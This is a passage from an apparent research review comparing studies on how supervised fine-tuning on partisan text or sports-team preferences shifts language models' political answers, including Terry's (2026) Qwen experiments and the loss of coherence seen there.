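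The size of these effects is less certain. The shifts were smaller in Gemma 3, at −0.04 and +0.09. On an external set of opinion questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Even training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift and the right-leaning model lost most of its shift.

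Fine-tuning a model on a preference can change its political answers without moving them towards the politics associated with that preference. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) used SFT to train one Qwen model to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. On nine political questions, both models' answers changed substantially, but in similar ways. Both became more supportive of gun rights and abortion, and both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, whereas the original model almost always gave 9.

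Part of the change may be a loss of coherence. When asked to explain a rating, the models sometimes contradicted it or wrote nonsense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry also suggests that the models had simply learned to state opinions, which the original model usually denied having, since every training example asked for a favourite team and gave one.

The training data may explain why the two studies differ. A paragraph about tax policy reveals much more about its writer's politics than the name of a football team does, and each of Terry's models was trained on fewer than a hundred team names. Both studies used SFT, so they show how a habit can spread but don't test how a reward would amplify it. Nobody has yet tested whether rewarding harmless preferences, such as a taste in music, would shift political opinions in the same way.
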